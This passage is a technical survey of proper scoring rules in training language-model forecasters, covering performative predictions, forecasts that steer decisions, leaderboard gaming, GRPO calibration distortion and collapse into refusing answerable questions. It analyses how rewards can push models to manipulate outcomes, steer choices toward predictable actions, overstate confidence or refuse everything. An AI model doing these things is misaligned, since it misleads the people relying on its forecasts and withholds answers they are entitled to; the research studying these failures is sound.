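A single outcome is also a noisy guide to whether a forecast was good. If a model honestly gives an event a 20% chance and the event happens, its Brier penalty is 0.64, while the penalty for an unjustified 60% would have been 0.16, so training reinforces the worse forecast. Over many similar questions the honest forecast does better, because the event fails to happen four times out of five. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that single outcomes may still teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises whatever happened. They also discuss rewards taken from prediction markets, which vary less but add bias. If a reward measures the squared distance from the market price, the model scores best by reporting the price it expects,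 even when its own evidence suggests the market is wrong.

Training on outcomes has worked well. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The model's Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than saying 50% every time, to 0.179. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.22 to 0.10. The trained model also had a better Brier score than the median of seven forecasts from the original model (0.239) and the much larger Qwen3 235B (0.211).

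Chandak and colleagues found that some of the calibration improvement from their forecasting training carried over to questions about established facts, in SimpleQA and two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. A proper score can reward research as well as honesty. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that searches for its own evidence loses reward both when it misses evidence and when it misreports what its evidence supports.

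### Comparing five proper rules

In theory, any strictly proper scoring rule should lead to the same honest forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five such rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions about politics, business, science and sport, and tested it on 965 others. Only the reward differed between runs.

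Three of the rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), weight decision thresholds unequally, unlike the Brier score. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to thresholds around 12%, and Beta(8,8) to those around 50%.

The researchers sampled five forecasts for each test question and pooled them. AUROC here is the chance that the forecast was higher for an event that happened than for one that didn't.

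| Training reward | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.110 | 0.186 | −0.56 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.043 | 0.165 | −0.51 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | −0.52 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | −0.53 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | −0.52 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | −0.55 | 0.737 |

For comparison, a forecaster who gave every test event a probability of 28.5%, the share that happened, would have a Brier score of 0.204. Training with each of the five rewards improved on the untrained model, but Beta(8,8) removed less than half of the model's calibration error.

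The same report is best under each rule, but the rules differ in how much less reward a worse one gets. The training algorithm, a version of GRPO, compares eight forecasts for each question. (Turtel and colleagues left out the usual division by the standard deviation, a step that can change which report earns the most.) The larger the difference in reward, the more strongly training shifts the model towards the better forecast, and a tiny difference has hardly any effect. The table shows the difference in reward between two forecasts in the same group when the event doesn't happen.

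| Forecasts compared | Log | Brier | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00008 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

All three rules favour the lower forecast in both rows. But Beta(8,8) makes the difference nearly 2,000 times larger in the middle of the scale than near the bottom, so it barely rewards the model for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% chance. This probably explains the poor calibration, since only 27% of the training events happened and many honest forecasts would have been low. Such a small difference in reward might be enough with unlimited training, but each run lasted only 200 steps.

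Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each improvement into three parts: less systematic bias, less random variation, and better use of relevant information. Reduced bias contributed most under every rule, though only narrowly for Beta(8,8). The trained models gave low probabilities far more often than the base model did, so they may have learned mostly that the events in such questions usually don't happen. Beyond reducing bias, the log score did more to reduce random variation, while the Brier score did more to improve the use of information.

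The main comparison used one training run per rule, so chance could account for the smaller differences. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, the Brier-trained model's advantage in AUROC disappeared, and the log-trained model had a slightly better average Brier score (0.165 against 0.166). The log-trained model was still better calibrated on average (ECE of 0.043 against 0.066), although its worst run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run. The two models also still improved in different ways.

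The results also depended on how the models were tested. With one forecast per question instead of five, Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score and the lowest ECE. Beta(8,8) had the worst Brier score and ECE of the trained models however the researchers tested it. They used the same settings for every reward, and some rewards might have done better with different ones. Average response length ranged from 363 tokens with the spherical score to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), so the runs didn't use equal computing power. The experiment therefore gives good reason to avoid Beta(8,8) for questions like these, but little basis for ranking the other four.

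### Forecasts that change the event

McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that a forecaster can't influence the event, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules still makes this assumption. Researchers call a forecast *performative* when making it can change what happens. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that such a forecast may make itself true or false.

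Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability may withdraw their money. As a simple case, suppose that a published forecast of q makes the chance of a run

c = 0.3 + 0.5q.

Each extra point in the forecast then adds half a point to the risk. A forecast of 60% is honest, because publishing it makes the chance exactly 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a *fixed point*. The expected Brier score is c(1 − c) + (q − c)², as before, but c now depends on q. Substituting for c reduces the formula to

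0.3 − 0.1q.

The honest forecast receives a penalty of 0.24, while a forecast of 100% receives 0.20, the lowest possible. The model therefore scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the true chance of one from 60% to 80%. Exaggerating adds a small penalty, but making the event easier to predict reduces the penalty by more. Under the log score, the best forecast is about 82%, which makes the chance of a run about 71%. The model still exaggerates, but the log score's unlimited penalty keeps it from claiming certainty.

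The cause is again the U-shaped curve of expected Brier rewards. A forecaster who can influence the event can raise the expected reward by moving the event's probability towards 0 or 1, much as a model can by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

The exaggeration grows with the forecaster's influence. Let α be the number of points by which the event's chance rises for each extra point in the forecast. When the best report under the Brier score lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives

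q − c = α(q − ½).

With α = 0.1 and a report of 90%, the forecast is 4 percentage points above the true chance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that every strictly proper rule has cases in which the only honest forecast doesn't score best. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, errors of 5 to 10 percentage points or more were common.

Honesty may not determine a single forecast either, because several forecasts may be honest. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own version of the bank example, the effect of the forecast follows a curve, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better, so either of the outer two beats the middle one. Under the paper's formula, the best report is 100%, which has an expected score of 0.054 and makes a run 94.6% likely, so the bank very probably fails its customers.

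A warning can have the opposite effect. Suppose 80% is the honest forecast that a disease outbreak will spread, and each extra point in the forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by half a point. The model then gets its best expected Brier score by understating the danger and forecasting 72.5%. The lower forecast prompts fewer precautions, which raises the true chance to about 84%.

Training on resolved events doesn't reward any of this directly, because the outcomes are already fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that learning can also lead to honest forecasts of live events, under suitable conditions, if each update treats the event's current probability as given. In the bank example, if a model starts by forecasting a 100% chance of a run, runs would happen 80% of the time, so its forecast would move to 80%. Runs would then happen 70% of the time, and the forecast would keep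 falling toward 60%, the fixed point where the forecast matches the frequency of runs. When there are several fixed points, the model's starting forecast determines which one it reaches, even if another would earn a better score.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways a model could come to exploit its influence anyway. It might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score and keep doing so after deployment. Developers or markets might also select models for their scores on live events. Little evidence exists yet on whether trained language models do this. Turtel and colleagues, for example, didn't test *Future-as-Label* with feedback from deployment.

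Changing the scoring rule can help with yes-or-no events. The error depends on how steep the curve of best expected rewards is compared with how sharply it bends, and an exponential curve can make that ratio arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best report can then be arbitrarily close to honest, provided the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. However, the reward becomes very uneven. With α = 0.5 and an error of at most one percentage point, their exponential rule penalizes a small misreport about 65 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. A model trained on it might learn little about events in the range where the penalty is small. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that any rule with such a guarantee must have this kind of imbalance, and that with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for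 Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs another class of rules that discourages manipulation of yes-or-no events, in a model that includes audits.

### Forecasts that decide which action to take

One way to remove a forecast's influence is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each possible response to it. The newspaper's AI could forecast the chance of a run if the central bank steps in and the chance if it doesn't. But if the central bank uses those forecasts to decide, the forecaster gains a new kind of influence, and nobody sees what would have happened under the option the bank rejected.

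Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how this stops a proper rule from rewarding honest forecasts. Hudson repeats their example, which works for any two actions. Suppose a doctor must choose between treatment A, which has a 50% chance of success, and treatment B, which has a 25% chance. The doctor asks a model for both probabilities, picks the treatment with the higher probability, and rewards the model with the log score for that treatment.

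If the model is honest, the doctor picks A, and the model's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the doctor picks B. The model's honest forecast for B then has an expected score of −0.56, which is higher because B's result is easier to predict, even though B is the worse treatment. The false claim about A doesn't lower the model's score because no patient receives A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee honest forecasts from a single forecaster when the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

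Hudson describes two earlier fixes. In the one by Chen and colleagues, the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, so any forecast might be tested. If the score is also divided by the probability of the chosen action, the forecaster can't gain by steering the choice. However, the doctor would have to be willing to use even terrible treatments occasionally, and would have to know the exact probability of choosing each one. In the one by Oesterheld and Conitzer, the expert picks the action and receives a reward in proportion to how good the result is. This requires a numerical measure of what the decision-maker wants, which is often hard to write down.

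Hudson's own proposal uses two or more forecasters. Each receives a proper score for the action taken, minus the average score of the others. Making the outcome easier to predict raises the others' scores too, so no forecaster gains from it. In the example, if one forecaster falsely claims that treatment A has a 20% chance and the other honestly reports 50%, the doctor uses the more optimistic forecast for each treatment and picks A. The honest forecaster's log score averages −0.69 and the other's −0.92, so after the subtraction the honest forecaster receives about 0.22 and the other about −0.22. If both made the false claim, the doctor would pick B and each would receive zero, but either could gain 0.22 by reporting 50% instead.

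The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that each responds to the others' reports in its own best interest. Under those conditions, the decision-maker picks the best action and gets honest forecasts for it. Forecasts for rejected actions can still be false, because honesty about them earns the same as a lie. If the decision-maker instead chooses at random among the acceptable actions, honesty earns more than lying for each of them, and there is no risk of taking a disastrous action. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only those in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss can achieve this result, so developers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

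The assumption that forecasters share the same knowledge is hard to meet. If one forecaster sincerely overrates a poor treatment, a doctor who follows the most optimistic forecast may use it. Hudson tested the method with small neural networks in an artificial task with eight actions and eight outcomes. With an ordinary score, the networks learned to steer the choice towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the benefit to the decision-maker levelled off. With the joint score, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. In one version, two slightly different predictions from the same network competed, and this also removed steering that a network had already learned. Hudson has not tested the method on language models or real events.

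### Prizes for the best forecaster

Even when forecasts can't affect events, a proper score no longer ensures that honesty is the best strategy if only the highest score wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, the second scores better whenever the event happens, so the first expects only a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% would raise that to 80%, because the first would then win whenever the event happens.

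The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games said he had modelled his competitors' entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Reinforcement learning normally rewards each forecast by its own score, so it doesn't create this incentive by itself. But developers also pick models from a leaderboard, which works like a contest. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that many questions may depend on one event, such as an election. Suppose 100 questions all depend on which of two equally likely candidates wins. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who answers as if a particular candidate were certain to win gets either 0 or 1, a worse average of 0.5, but has an even chance of topping the leaderboard. If developers compare many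 models, the winner may be an overconfident one that guessed correctly. Paleka and colleagues say it was unclear whether language models were using such a strategy. They recommend testing forecasters over several periods with different starting dates, so that one lucky guess can't determine the ranking.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has only a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance is one half plus half the amount by which their score exceeds the other's, where a score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. In the example above, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time by honestly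 reporting 80%, and 49.4% by reporting 95%.

Judging by these numbers, a single lottery does little to identify the better forecaster. If there are many events, the organisers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The better forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of events grows. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if learning the result of one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Questions that depend on the same election don't meet this condition. For correlated events, Witkowski and colleagues have a single-lottery version that keeps the incentive to be honest but is less reliable at finding the best forecaster.

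### Choosing and resolving the questions

A proper score rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training questions, which may differ from those in the world. Suppose 100 possible events each have a 30% chance of happening. Thirty happen, and the news reports all of them. Of the 70 that don't, half leave no clear record, so the developers drop them. The training set contains 30 events that happened and 35 that didn't, so a forecast of about 46% scores best. The model's forecasts will be calibrated on the training questions but too high when users ask about similar events.

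Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that their resolver couldn't settle with high confidence, so their data could contain a bias of this kind, in either direction. Chandak and colleagues started with about 745,000 candidate questions from news articles and kept 7%. They acknowledge that relying on news skews the selection, and that some articles report events late, which makes those events easier to "predict".

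The fact that a question has been resolved can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question that asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A "yes" couldn't have been confirmed before 2026, so if the question is being graded in 2025, the answer must be "no". At least 3.8% of one widely used set of questions had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of another set was trivial for a similar reason. In a third set, which a program had generated from news, simple classifiers reached more than 80% accuracy by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

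Evidence from after the cutoff can also leak in. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, and still found pages about American politics ranked highly, one with the wrong date. A model trained with such hints would learn to trust its evidence more than it should when forecasting unresolved events. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly news archives instead of live search engines. More than 40% of their selected questions originally contained the answer, and training without removing these leaks made the model's forecasts worse.

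Mistakes in recording outcomes have the opposite effect and reward over-hedging. If the resolver records the wrong outcome for a random 3% of questions, an event with a 1% chance of happening has about a 4% chance of being recorded as a "yes" (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03 ≈ 0.04). A forecaster then gets the best expected Brier or log score by reporting 4%. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated system, and note that the prediction market Polymarket has also resolved questions wrongly. Errors of this size hardly matter for a forecast of 50%, but they can hide the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance.

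## How the training algorithm can undo a proper reward

Under a proper reward, honest forecasts score highest on average, but this helps only if training maximizes that average. Many algorithms rescale the rewards first, and the usual form of GRPO does so in a way that can push honest forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Training with rewards for declining to answer can also fail by producing a model that refuses every question, including ones it could answer correctly.

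### What GRPO does with a reward

GRPO compares a group of responses to the same prompt by converting each reward r into an *advantage*:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58.

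Subtracting the mean reward does no harm. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so subtracting the same constant from every reward can't favour one response over another. The mean includes each response's own reward, and Ye and colleagues prove that this multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G for a group of G responses, or 7/8 for a group of eight, without changing its direction.

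With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation is also fairly harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this division gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions. But a higher chance of answering a question correctly still counts as an improvement, so the best policy for that question doesn't change. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on a large set of mathematics problems.

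### How the division distorts a forecast

Forecasting is different because all the forecasts in a group share one outcome, which the model can't know in advance. Let s1 be the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens and s0 the standard deviation if it doesn't. GRPO divides by s1 in the first case and by s0 in the second. Over many events with probability p, the two outcomes therefore carry weights of p/s1 and (1 − p)/s0 instead of p and 1 − p. A proper score then favours the forecast

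(p/s1) / (p/s1 + (1 − p)/s0).

With p = 0.7, s1 = 0.1 and s0 = 0.3, the weights are 7 and 1, and the best forecast is 7/8, or 87.5%. The formula is an approximation for large groups. It returns the true probability only if the two spreads are equal.

The spread of scores within a group usually depends on the outcome. Suppose a group contains forecasts of 70%, 75% and 80%, scored with the Brier score. If the event happens, the penalties run from 0.04 to 0.09, a range of 0.05. If it doesn't, they run from 0.49 to 0.64, a range of 0.15. Dividing by the spread shrinks the second set of differences, which discourage overconfidence, by a factor of three relative to the first.

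The distortion then feeds itself. Once the forecasts gather around 87.5%, s0 is about seven times s1, and the favoured forecast rises to about 94%. When they gather there, it rises again. In general, if the forecasts lie close to some value q, the ratio of s0 to s1 is about q/(1 − q). This holds for the Brier score, the log score and any other smooth strictly proper rule, because the formulas in the first section give slopes of (1 − q)G″(q) when the event happens and −qG″(q) when it doesn't. Dividing by the spreads cancels everything except the signs, so the average push on the forecast is proportional to

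p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The linear rule from the first section has the same slope. The push doesn't depend on q, so it moves the forecast past the honest value, to the top of the scale if p is above one half and to the bottom if p is below it.

### Experiments with noisy outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own random chance of a "yes". A minimal model chose a forecast from 1% to 99% for each category and received the log score as its reward. GRPO drove the forecasts to 99% in categories where "yes" was more likely than not and to 1% in the rest. Without the division by the rewards' standard deviation, the forecasts matched the true frequencies.

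Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3 4B to predict the chance of a strong effect in real experiments where biologists had turned down the activity of one gene and measured the effect on a group of others. They also tried two other algorithms, neither of which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of responses. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) subtracts a reward predicted by a second trained model.

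| Algorithm | Artificial: ECE | Artificial: AUROC | Artificial: accuracy | Genes: ECE | Genes: AUROC | Genes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem here because it counts only whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50%. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, events forecast at 99% happen about 75% of the time. That is a gap of 0.24, which is close to the artificial result.

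The gene result overstates the damage a careful developer would see, because stopping training earlier would have limited it. GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the model at the same late point as the others to see where it would end up. They suspected that other strictly proper scores would produce the same overconfidence but proved no general result. The slope calculation above supports their suspicion for groups of similar forecasts.

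Rewards for confidence in the model's own answers, such as RLCR, are less exposed to this distortion because a group can contain both right and wrong answers to the same question, and the same divisor then applies to both. If the model gives the same answer every time, the group's answers are all right or all wrong, and the distortion returns.

### More than two outcomes

In their work on the forecasting agent AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. Training favours a forecast that weights each outcome by its probability divided by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs. If likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, this forecast is too confident. Other patterns of spreads can flatten it or move probability between outcomes. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, with spreads of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The weights are 2.5,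 3 and 2, so the favoured forecast is about 33%, 40% and 27%, which wrongly puts the second candidate first. The spreads change as the model does, so this describes the pull at one moment in training, and the final forecast may differ.

In AlphaBet, a language model searches a dated news archive and forecasts the same event at several points before it resolves. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, using the Brier score as the reward and leaving out the division. Their Brier scores sum the squared errors for every outcome, as Brier did, so they can reach 2. On later Polymarket events, the model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624, but its log score was still about 0.4 worse than that of the crowd's forecasts on the same dates. On FutureX, a separate benchmark,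 its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers gave the evidence found by one version of the model to the other. With the same evidence, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the original's. The evidence found by the trained model improved either version's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the measured gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, the skill that the division damages.

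The researchers tested the division by training matched models with and without it. With the log score as the reward, the model trained with the division had a Brier score of 0.779, compared with 0.687 for the model trained without it (lower is better). With the Brier score as the reward, the figures were 0.763 and 0.673, but about half of that gap came from unusable outputs, which received the worst possible score. The model trained with the division produced 121 of them in 3,188 forecasts, and the other model produced 3. Among forecasts that were valid for both models, the division still worsened the scores, mainly through poorer calibration, and made the forecasts too extreme. The share of top forecasts that were correct didn't differ significantly.

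A smaller change to the formula can also make a proper score improper. To avoid infinite penalties, Ye and colleagues' log reward treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. If an event with a 0.05% chance happens, the model then gets the same penalty whether it said 0.05% or zero. If the event doesn't happen, the model gets a slightly higher reward for having said zero. The effect is tiny here, but developers can avoid it by limiting the probabilities the model may state instead of the penalties it may receive.

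### When training ends in constant refusal

Under the threshold reward with a penalty of 0.1 for a wrong answer, answering scores better on average than refusing when the model is more than about 9% sure. If the model has a 20% chance of being right, answering scores 0.12 on average, but many groups of responses will contain only wrong answers and refusals. In those groups refusals score slightly higher than wrong answers, and in groups with a right answer, that answer scores much higher than the rest. The 9% threshold comes from the balance between these small and large differences.

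GRPO's division removes that balance, as He and colleagues found in their threshold experiments. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove in *EchoSpec* that the penalty's size cancels out in any group made up only of wrong answers and refusals. When they trained search agents with a penalty of 0.1 and the division, the agents declined 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Subtracting the mean without dividing kept the penalty's size in the training signal.

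Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this failure the "abstention trap". They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions with the reward from *TruthRL*, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Among the groups of responses to the same question that could teach the model about abstaining, the most common kind contained wrong answers and refusals but no correct answers, so early training pushed strongly towards refusal. With the smallest batch size they tried, the model soon declined every question. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

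The fix makes the reward depend on the group of responses. If at least one response is right, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and refusals earn −1. If none is right, refusals earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which doesn't favor a refusal over a wrong answer. In the second, all questions use the new reward. The table shows results on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, as percentages of all questions.

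| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 |
| Llama, +1/0/−1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen, prompt only | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen, +1/0/−1 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 2.1 |

KARL recovered many right answers, but it also lowered the confidence at which answering earns more than refusing. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer, each with the same independent chance of being right. A refusal then earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, so answering earns more on average once that chance exceeds about 20%, compared with 50% under the original reward. Qwen's results fit this. Only 43% of the extra answers it gave under KARL were right, so by the original reward's standard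 it was bluffing and scored worse than before. Gao and colleagues prefer KARL based on a different measure, which gives more credit for answering.

The mixture in the first stage also mattered. When Gao and colleagues used only right-or-wrong rewards in that stage, Llama stopped refusing altogether. The second stage couldn't bring refusals back because Llama never produced one to reward.

*TIAR* (2026) keeps the threshold at 50% but makes the reward for refusing depend on each question's difficulty. If a share p of the attempts in a group is right, the reward is 1 − 2p for refusing and averages 2p − 1 for answering. The two rewards are still equal at p = 50%, but elsewhere the difference between them is twice as large as under the +1/0/−1 reward.

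### Collapse without the division

Leaving out the division doesn't always prevent collapse. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that first decides whether to answer. When the model almost always refuses, it rarely samples an answer, so training has few chances to reinforce answering, even where answering would earn more reward. The average update to the model's tendency to answer shrinks in proportion to its chance of answering.

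In their analysis, three conditions together cause collapse:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The model uses a shared, limited signal to decide which questions to answer, so learning to refuse hard questions also makes it refuse easy ones.
- Refusal is one of the actions that training rewards.

The average reward rises throughout training, from below zero toward zero, as the model stops answering. A developer who watches only the reward curve therefore sees steady improvement.

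Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with RLOO, using a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions chosen to meet the first condition. The model's first token had to be either a sign that it would answer or a refusal. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median chance of answering fell from about 100% to under 1% within ten steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%, so the hard questions had caused the collapse on the easy ones.

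In a single run, a 7B model collapsed just as fast and gave almost no answers for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, although most developers would have stopped the run long before that. By the end, its median chance of answering was back at 100%, but the average was 65%.

When refusals dominate, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards adds a further error. A lone answer among seven refusals has an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training then favours answering above 50% confidence, even if the developers chose a penalty of 4.5 to set the threshold at 82%. Che and colleagues prove that discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones, a common way to save computing time, doesn't change the expected push towards refusal per response sampled.

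Their fix removes refusal from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the developers withhold low-confidence answers afterwards. The reward is the RLCR formula with the reward for correctness doubled. Under the original formula, an honest answer with a chance p of being right receives an average reward of p². This is nearly flat when p is close to zero, so a model that rarely succeeds gains almost nothing by improving slightly. Doubling the correctness reward changes the average to p + p², which rises noticeably with p even near zero.

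With this reward, the share of questions the 1.5B model answered after the confidence cut-off rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model ended up answering 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. These confidences came from a small classifier that took the model's internal state as input, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could state them in words.

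*TruthRL* reported no runaway refusal with the +1/0/−1 reward. Che and colleagues suggest that its questions, many of which came with search results, may have been easy enough that answering had a positive average reward. *TruthRL*'s threshold was also 50%, the only value that the division does not change when answers are rare.

### The pull of a reference model

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This keeps training from wrecking the model's language or exploiting flaws in the reward. The standard penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' response probabilities. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the policy that maximises reward minus penalty:

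new probability of a response ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β).

Even perfect training therefore doesn't always produce the response with the highest reward. Suppose a model is 70% confident in an answer, and the reference model outputs "70%" a tenth of the time and "90%" the rest of the time. Under the Brier score, the honest report scores 0.04 higher on average. The best policy outputs "70%" only 23% of the time with β = 0.04, and 86% of the time with β = 0.01.

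Small errors are harder to remove because proper scores are nearly flat around the honest report. Saying 72% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by only 0.0004. Even with β = 0.001, that difference multiplies the odds of saying 70% rather than 72% by about 1.5, compared with the reference model. When GRPO's division enlarges small reward differences before the penalty is added, the penalty has less effect. Developers who remove the division may therefore need a smaller β.

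Che and colleagues work out the shift for a simpler penalty, β/2 times the squared distance between the stated confidence and the reference model's. The best report is then

p + β/(2 + β) × (reference confidence − p).

With a belief of 70%, a reference confidence of 95% and β = 0.5, the model does best to state 75%.

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k rounds of this have the same optimum as dividing β by k. Each round therefore increases the reward's influence relative to the original model's, which helps honesty only if the reward is proper.

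If the reward is indifferent or improper, the pull toward the reference model can protect calibration. Right-or-wrong grading gives the same reward to "1869, 70%" and "1869, 99%", so the formula leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model. *CARE-RFT* (2026) modifies the penalty to try to preserve the base model's calibration while improving its reasoning.

However, the standard penalty for diverging from the reference model can't be relied on to prevent collapse into refusal. If the reference model answers 88% of questions, a model that refuses all of them has a divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1 per question. At β = 0.01, that subtracts 0.02 points per question, while answering everything at 50% accuracy loses 1.75 points per question when the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5. Che and colleagues show that the pull back towards the reference model fades as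 answers become rare, just as the reward signal does. Reversing the direction of the divergence would avoid this, because the reversed divergence grows without limit as the chance of answering approaches zero.

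## Human preference labels

Most requests to a chatbot, such as those for a travel plan or a summary, have no answer key that a program could check responses against. Developers instead train the chatbot on people's preferences, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts what raters will prefer, and its score becomes the chatbot's reward in reinforcement learning.

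This process trains a reward model and a chatbot, but only the reward model gets a proper score, meaning one it maximizes by honestly forecasting the raters' choices. The chatbot is rewarded for giving answers that get chosen.

### Predicting the rater

The reward model gives each response a number, R. Developers usually turn these numbers into a forecast with the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons and which also underlies chess ratings:

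P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response. A lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 3 means 95%.

For each pair, the training loss is −ln of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. This is the log score again, so the average loss is lowest when the forecasts match how often raters choose each response. If they choose a confident answer over a hedged one 70% of the time, the best lead for the confident answer is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

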